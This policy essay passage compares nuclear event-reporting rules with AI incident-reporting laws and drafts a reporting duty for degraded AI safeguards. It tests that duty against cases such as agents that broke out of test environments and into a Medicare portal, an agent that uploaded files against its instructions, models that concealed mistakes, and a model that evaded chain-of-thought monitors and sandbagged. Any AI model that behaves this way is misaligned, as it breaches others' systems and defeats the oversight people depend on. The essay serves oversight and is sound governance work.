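A change to the older rules does not automatically change Part 53. The 2024 analysis left small modular and advanced reactors out of its estimates, partly because some may be licensed under other parts of the regulations and partly because the NRC based its forecast of future notifications on the record of large water-cooled reactors. The staff member's objection to the draft therefore has merit for new designs. The NRC has decades of evidence about which notifications from existing plants were unnecessary, but no comparable record for reactors cooled by gas or molten salt.

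The guidance on degraded barriers is also harder to apply to these reactors, because its examples come from water-cooled plants. A reactor with a different fuel or coolant may contain its radioactive material by other means, so its licensee and the NRC will have to work out what counts as serious degradation. At first, they will have no past reports from similar plants for comparison.

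## What AI laws require when a safeguard fails without harm

A nuclear licensee must report a containment valve left open even if nothing has escaped through it. AI developers have no general duty to report a safeguard failure that causes no harm in California, New York or the European Union, where the main reporting laws mostly apply once a failure has caused harm. An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing severe harm. A common example is a misuse classifier, a separate program that screens users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones.

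### California and New York

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report any "critical safety incident", which can be:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
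- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

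Under SB 53, only the item on deception by a model can require a report before anyone is hurt or anything is damaged. That item does not cover a safeguard that breaks or that an employee disables. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been injured, the developer does not have to report the theft.

The legislature narrowed the definition to address opponents' concerns. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made for this purpose. One limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

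The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same four kinds of incident. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and it applies from 1 January 2027. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 15 days from discovery in California and 72 hours in New York from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. New York developers therefore have less room to delay a report by prolonging their analysis than nuclear licensees have under the NRC's 2024 supplement.

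In both states, a report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description, and say whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or what it has done to prevent a recurrence, whereas a nuclear plant must explain both in a licensee event report (LER). The developer may amend its report later but does not have to.

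The public will see very little of this, because California and New York both exempt the reports from their public-records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's first is due a year later. Outsiders will therefore not be able to check a state's handling of a particular case in the way Lochbaum checked the NRC's.

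Both laws also allow a developer to follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state office has designated it as equivalent or stricter.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

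A broken safeguard could count as a "malfunctioning", but it is reportable only if it leads to one of those results. The Act is slightly broader than the American laws here, because a breach of fundamental rights need not involve physical injury. The reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm.

| | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
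| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, except for deception by a model | Yes, except for deception by a model | Yes, including breaches of fundamental rights |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | – |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for 24-hour reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Public authorities |

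According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models called for developers to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyse its root causes. That would make the reports more like LERs. But the paper noted that the EU had not yet described how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

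### A classifier switched off for nine days

Suppose an employee at a large AI company changes some settings and accidentally disconnects the classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A colleague notices nine days later and reconnects it. The company searches its logs and finds no misuse.

It does not have to report the outage under any of the three laws. The table shows how the answer changes with the facts.

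| What the company finds | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| No known misuse | No report | No report |
| A user obtained detailed instructions for a weapon, but nobody has been hurt | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The model disabled the classifier itself and deceived the company about it | Report, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report unless harm follows |
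| A user built a weapon with the model's help and killed one person | Unclear | Report within 10 days |

The weapon instructions are the most troubling case. The two states' 24-hour rule covers only a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk. Read literally, the event must fit one of the four definitions of such an incident, and three of those require that harm has already occurred. A responsible company would call the police anyway. It is unclear whether the single death qualifies, because a catastrophic risk is defined as one involving more than 50 people or $1 billion. A court would have to decide whether a much smaller attack counts as such a risk materialising.

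The outage might still be illegal. In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company promised in its framework to keep the classifier running at all times, the nine-day gap could be a violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, or $3 million for a repeat. But neither law requires the company to report a breach of its own framework, and a company that volunteers the information may give the state evidence for a fine. Nuclear licensees face the same risk, as at Palisades, but they break the law if they hide a reportable condition.

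The state could learn about the outage in other ways. California protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation, though lawmakers removed contractors from that protection. Large developers must also send both states regular summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments of their internal use of models. These summaries might mention a failure of the company's own monitoring, but probably not the failure of a classifier that served outside customers. The company is not allowed to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, so it could keep quiet about the outage but could not claim that the classifier had never been off.

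A company's claim of "no known misuse" also depends on how thoroughly it searched and what its logs contain. None of the incident definitions covers a failure to search for misuse. At Davis-Besse, boric acid left on the reactor head hid the evidence that would have required a report, and an AI company with poor logs could likewise miss evidence that would require one.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear reporting

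Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed a reporting duty that could cover the classifier case. He based it partly on the NRC's criteria, including the criterion for conditions that could have prevented the removal of residual heat. He also cited one of Millstone's 2024 reports about its secondary containment. He used these examples to argue that a regulator should be told about precursors even when no disaster was close. He found similar duties in other fields, such as the requirement that laboratories tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill.

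Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack. The developer would then have 24 hours from discovery to report "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". A government agency could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

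Whether the company had to report the nine-day outage would depend on its case for the model's safety. If it had relied on the classifier to keep weapon instructions from users, the outage would weaken that case, and the company would have to report it even if no one had misused the model. If it had shown that the model lacked the knowledge to help anyone build a weapon, the outage might not weaken the case at all. This distinction is sensible and resembles the NRC's practice of judging equipment by the functions that the plant's safety analysis relies on.

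Ortega preferred this test to a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. He thought on-call staff might be unable to judge quickly whether serious harm was plausible, for example if a model was about to help flood a water treatment plant's computers with traffic and no infrastructure expert was available. If the company had written its case in advance, it would already have done much of the thinking.

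Ortega's test sets no threshold of seriousness, because it covers "any event" that weakens a claim. The NRC has dealt with the same weakness in its old "outside the design basis" criterion. If a company claimed that a classifier blocked 99% of dangerous requests and it blocked 98%, the company would presumably have to report the shortfall. Ortega left the standard of evidence for future research. He also acknowledged that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggested that the agency could review each case before release to ensure that it included the important claims.

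*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology for AI. Ortega's is the only work on incident reporting cited in its domestic safety section. The other works in the review mostly discuss subjects such as arms races, treaties, international agencies, liability and risk management. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, changes quickly and is hard to monitor from outside. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

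The difficulty of monitoring AI is a weaker objection to a reporting duty than to a treaty, because the company already knows that its classifier was off. The difficulty matters more for enforcing the duty. The NRC's resident inspectors may notice a missing report, but the California and New York laws don't provide for similar inspectors inside AI companies.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have them. They leave open what developers should be required to report. Some researchers want every incident and near miss reported, which would strengthen oversight of emerging risks but create more work for developers and the agencies reading the reports. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer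 that reported only what its monitors flagged could therefore miss many problems, including a classifier that raises no alerts because it is off.

Public databases of AI incidents are unlikely to fill the gap. Some accept near misses, but Ezell and colleagues point out that these databases rely largely on public information and usually lack sensitive material such as a model's reasoning. A safeguard outage that nobody outside the company noticed would probably never appear in one.

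### The case for keeping near-miss reports voluntary

The EU's cyber security rules are a useful precedent for a lighter approach. The NIS2 directive, which covers critical infrastructure and other important services, lets companies report near misses but does not require it. It defines a near miss as an event that "could have compromised" data or services "but that was successfully prevented". The Cyber Resilience Act also makes near-miss reporting voluntary for manufacturers of digital products.

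Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025), in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*, consider it sensible not to require reports of near misses. Monitoring systems produce huge numbers of alerts, most of which are false and many of which are in incompatible formats. Mandatory reporting would probably have required large investments and a lot of coordination, and the important reports might have been hard to find among the rest. They go too far in treating near misses as false alarms, because an attack that a firewall stops is still a real attack. But their practical argument is strong, and it applies to AI. A misuse classifier on a popular model may block many requests every day, and a separate report on each would be useless.

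The argument is much weaker for a classifier that is switched off, because an outage leaves no safeguard in place, whereas a blocked request shows that the safeguard worked. The NRC similarly asks for reports of pumps that could not have run, but not of every pump that starts normally in a test. Outages of an important safeguard should also be far rarer than blocked requests, so the number of reports would be easier to manage.

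The EU's cyber rules also make some reporting mandatory before serious harm occurs. Under NIS2, a company must report a significant incident, including one that "is capable of causing severe operational disruption" but has not yet done so. It must give an initial warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report, including the root cause, within a month. Ruohonen and colleagues note that companies have no guidance on when an incident counts as "capable of" causing such disruption. The NRC's "could have" wording raises a similar problem.

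The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that voluntary reporting would be enough. Few companies took part in the nuclear industry's early reliability data scheme, and the NRC stopped relying on voluntary reports of cyber attacks. AI companies would also need a suitable place to send voluntary reports. Companies using California's reporting system are asked to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a company that wanted to disclose the nine-day outage could not truthfully say that it does.

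## Writing a degraded-safeguard duty for AI

A developer can also disclose its failures without waiting for a law. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it will investigate and disclose cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify someone outside the company.

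OpenAI decides what to publish, and the framework is about the behaviour of models, so it might not cover a classifier that an employee switched off by mistake. The law also leaves gaps. After OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts, Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required the company to disclose the incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident does not fit cleanly into any of the EU code's reporting categories.

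### An illustrative criterion

The wording in this table is only an illustration, adapted from the nuclear rules. It is not the text of any law or bill.

| Part | Illustrative wording | Nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Named safeguards | A developer must list in its safety framework every safeguard it relies on to prevent severe harm, whether in public use, internal use or testing. | Technical specifications |
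| Stated function | For each safeguard, the developer must state what the safeguard has to do and the lowest acceptable performance. | Design basis |
| Seriousness threshold | The developer must report a safeguard that falls below that minimum while a model depends on it, unless another listed safeguard was working and could have done the same job alone. | Serious degradation; the exemption for equipment with a working backup |
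| "Could have prevented" test | The same duty applies to an event or condition that could have prevented a safeguard from doing its job, even if nothing put the safeguard to the test. | Possible loss of a safety function |
| Single cause | The exemption for a working backup does not apply if one cause weakened, or could have weakened, two or more listed safeguards. | The two shared-cause criteria |
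| Clock | The developer must notify the regulator within 24 hours of discovery and send a written report within 60 days. Discovery is when an employee or contractor first has good reason to suspect the problem. | Event notifications and LERs; the cyber rule on discovery |
| Affected parties | If the failure reached someone else's systems, the developer must tell the owner within 24 hours of identifying them, and confirm that a person has received the message. | The staffed NRC Operations Center |
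| Look-back period | The duty covers any condition that existed within three years of its discovery. | The three-year limit |
| Retraction | The developer may withdraw a report by explaining why the safeguard would have worked. The original stays on file. | Retracted event notifications |
| Recorded only | The developer must record smaller shortfalls, and failures with a working backup, in an internal log that the regulator can inspect. | Corrective action program |

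The minimum performance matters most. Suppose a company aims for its classifier to block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and would stop relying on it below 95%. The company would record a fall to 98% in its internal log but would have to report a fall to 90%. Requiring reports only for falls below the minimum avoids the trouble the NRC had with its old "outside the design basis" item. The nine-day classifier outage would be reportable unless another listed safeguard could have blocked the same requests.

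The exemption for backups doesn't apply when a single flaw could weaken both safeguards. For example, a company might screen both the user's request and the model's answer, and either filter might be enough on its own. But if the company trained both filters on the same examples, a gap in those examples could weaken both, and the company would have to report the gap.

Ortega designed his proposal for models already available to the public, although he noted that companies could write safety cases for internal use too. Two of the three failures discussed below happened during internal use or testing, so the draft has to cover both.

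He chose the 24-hour deadline himself, as a compromise between the developer's need to consult experts and the government's need to contain some incidents quickly. The draft's definition of discovery follows the NRC's cyber rule, not its 2024 supplement on degraded barriers, because waiting for a full evaluation is risky when an AI agent may already be inside someone else's computers.

Most minor cases would go in the internal log. OpenAI's first six public reports describe some models concealing mistakes, which a company could normally just log. Another incident is harder to classify. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of agents that OpenAI had told to work only with local files. One of them uploaded files to the public internet to share them with the others. This would be a reportable containment failure if OpenAI was relying on a sealed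 environment to prevent severe harm, but it would go in the log if the agent had merely ignored an instruction.

### Three cases from 2026

The table applies the draft to three cases, assuming that each company had listed the safeguard concerned.

| Case | Discovery | What the draft would require | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | 23 July | Notify the regulator by 24 July and the three affected organisations by 25 July | Notified the organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July |
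| Reduced monitorability of GPT-6 Astra | During testing, before 3 September | Notify the regulator within 24 hours if monitoring fell below its stated minimum; otherwise, record the finding | Published the finding on 3 September, the day of release |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | By 12 August | Notify the regulator and the Australian agency by 13 August | Emailed the agency on 10 September |

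Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computers. To measure what the models can do, it runs these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses on public models, so safety depends on containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that some test environments that Anthropic ran with a partner company, Irregular, had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents date from April.

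Under the draft, the open connection would have been reportable even if no model had used it. The case resembles the open valves at Palisades. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic would have sent the regulator one report. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or several. The NRC treats failures with a common cause as one reportable event. That also seems right here, because six separate reports could have obscured the misconfiguration that caused the failures.

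Under the draft, the affected organisations would have been warned only about two days earlier. The much longer delay was between April and July, when nobody at either company knew the connection was open. As at Davis-Besse, a duty that starts at discovery has little effect until someone looks for a problem. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review two days later and found all three incidents within another day. This is good evidence for sharing reports between developers. Nozzle cracks at Oconee led to the inspection at Davis-Besse in a similar way.

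GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because nothing had broken. Astra writes out its reasoning as it works, in a text called a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control what it wrote and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

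OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A model that is harder to monitor but misbehaves less often could be safer overall.

Whether OpenAI would have had to report the decline depends on the minimum it had set. The safety overview compares Astra with the older model but gives no level at which OpenAI would stop relying on the monitor. Without such a minimum, the draft would probably have required only an entry in the internal log, a poor result for a safeguard this important. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a warning that such monitoring is "a core part of our misalignment safety".

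Good training cannot do a monitor's job, because the monitor is there to catch a model whose training has failed. For the same reason, a nuclear plant cannot use intact fuel cladding to excuse a hole in the containment. If Astra had fallen below a stated minimum, OpenAI might still have argued that the model's better behaviour was a working backup, since it describes alignment (training a model to do what people intend) as its primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

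A reporting duty is still an awkward way to deal with this kind of change, because OpenAI was using the monitor on a different model and the monitor itself had not deteriorated. A regulator would do better to review the evidence before release, when it could still influence the decision. OpenAI did tell the public on the day of release, so the draft would mainly have given a regulator earlier notice and outsiders a minimum against which to judge the result.

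The Medicare case is the clearest of the three. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved some non-public data, but the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

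Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of agent tests and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody dealt with it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

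Under the draft, Services Australia would have heard about the incident four weeks earlier. The first notice could have been short. OpenAI would have said that an agent had entered a system without permission, named the portal, and explained that it was still working out what the agent had done. It would have sent the regulator the same information, along with a description of its own failed control.

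Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information". That view is close to the NRC's reasoning about cyber attacks. Kwon also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new measures include notifying affected parties immediately.

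How OpenAI gave notice mattered, as well as when. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the method "unacceptable", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Under the draft, OpenAI would have had to confirm that a person had received the message. Ortega's suggestion of named contacts at each company and agency, and a telephone line staffed at all hours, would make this easier. But a duty on developers cannot correct slow communication inside a government. Services Australia rated the breach "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September.

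The case also raises a question about jurisdiction, because a reactor stays in one country but an American company's agent can enter a computer in Australia. Either the US regulator would need an arrangement for passing the report on, or Australia would need its own rule. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this.

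### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear plants report under an operating licence, and the NRC can order a plant to shut down. AI developers have no such licence. A legislature can still impose a reporting duty directly, as California and New York have done for a narrower set of incidents, but enforcement is weaker without a licence. The fines in those states' laws are small for a large developer, and the regulator could not stop a company from using a model whose safeguard had failed unless a new law gave the regulator that power.

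The lack of technical specifications is more damaging. Under the draft, developers choose their own safeguards and minimum standards, so they could avoid reports by listing few safeguards or setting low standards. A law could make it harder to list too few by naming functions that every framework must cover, such as keeping agents out of systems they have no permission to enter. Under Ortega's proposed review, the agency could also require broad claims, for example that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Even an unforeseen failure would then contradict one of the company's claims.

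Neither measure solves the problem of low minimums. The NRC can compare a plant's limits with accident calculations and engineering codes, but an AI regulator has no comparable basis for deciding how often a monitor must catch a model that is trying to evade it. This objection has no adequate reply yet, and Astra shows that the problem affects one of the safeguards developers rely on.

Without resident inspectors, a regulator would also struggle to tell when a developer had failed to report. Victims may not notice either, as the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

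The best reply is that an AI developer can store the transcript of every test, whereas no nuclear plant has a complete history of the corrosion under its paint. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and an outside auditor with the same access could check for unreported failures months later. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs and make them available to investigators on request. The draft would need a similar requirement, because its three-year look-back period is useless if the company has deleted the evidence.

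Such audits could be expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using its own models to help. An auditor could check a sample for much less, but might miss rare failures like the six runs at Anthropic. Logs also do not help when the safeguard that failed is the one that should have been recording. Audits can therefore partly replace inspectors, but only if the law gives auditors access.

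A reporting duty for AI could begin before there is an agreed risk model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimates of the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over models, but OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing part of its approach. No regulator could calculate an AI equivalent of core damage probability from a report about a broken classifier. But the nuclear reporting criteria mostly depend on whether equipment could do its job, not on a calculated probability, and the NRC's first precursor study used rough models. AI reports could help analysts build better models. Until then, a regulator would have to rank reports by judgement, and could not show how much risk the duty had removed.

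Safeguards also change much faster than pumps. By the time a developer sends its 60-day report, it may have replaced both the model and the classifier. The report can still be useful if it focuses on the safeguard's function and the cause of the problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's containment failures had different technical causes, since OpenAI's models broke out and Anthropic's used a connection that was already open. Even so, news of OpenAI's failure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Lessons about unclear responsibilities between a developer and a contractor should also remain useful after the model is replaced.

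Rapid change is a much greater problem for statistics, and rewording the draft would not fix it. Analysts can estimate the failure rate of a diesel generator because plants run similar machines for decades. A classifier may change too soon for them to estimate a meaningful rate, and a fall in reports would be even harder to interpret than the fall in LERs.

Finally, a report about a weak safeguard could help attackers. For most failures, the developer can describe what happened without explaining how to repeat it. Anthropic published dates, causes and consequences but withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. The NRC's cyber rule similarly separates a public summary from a restricted narrative. A regulator could also warn other developers privately.

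Secrecy can also protect people from embarrassment. During the Medicare case, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He may have had good security reasons, but if the organisations involved can block publication, some failures will probably never become public. A regulator could set a date for publishing a summary and allow extensions only while the weakness remains open to attack.

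This works for a misconfigured connection, which engineers can close in a day, but not for a weakness that many models share and nobody knows how to fix. Even a brief public summary of such a weakness could show attackers where to look. The regulator might have to keep the report secret indefinitely, and its files would become a target. Outsiders would then have no way to check whether the regulator had responded well, and the draft does not adequately address this problem.
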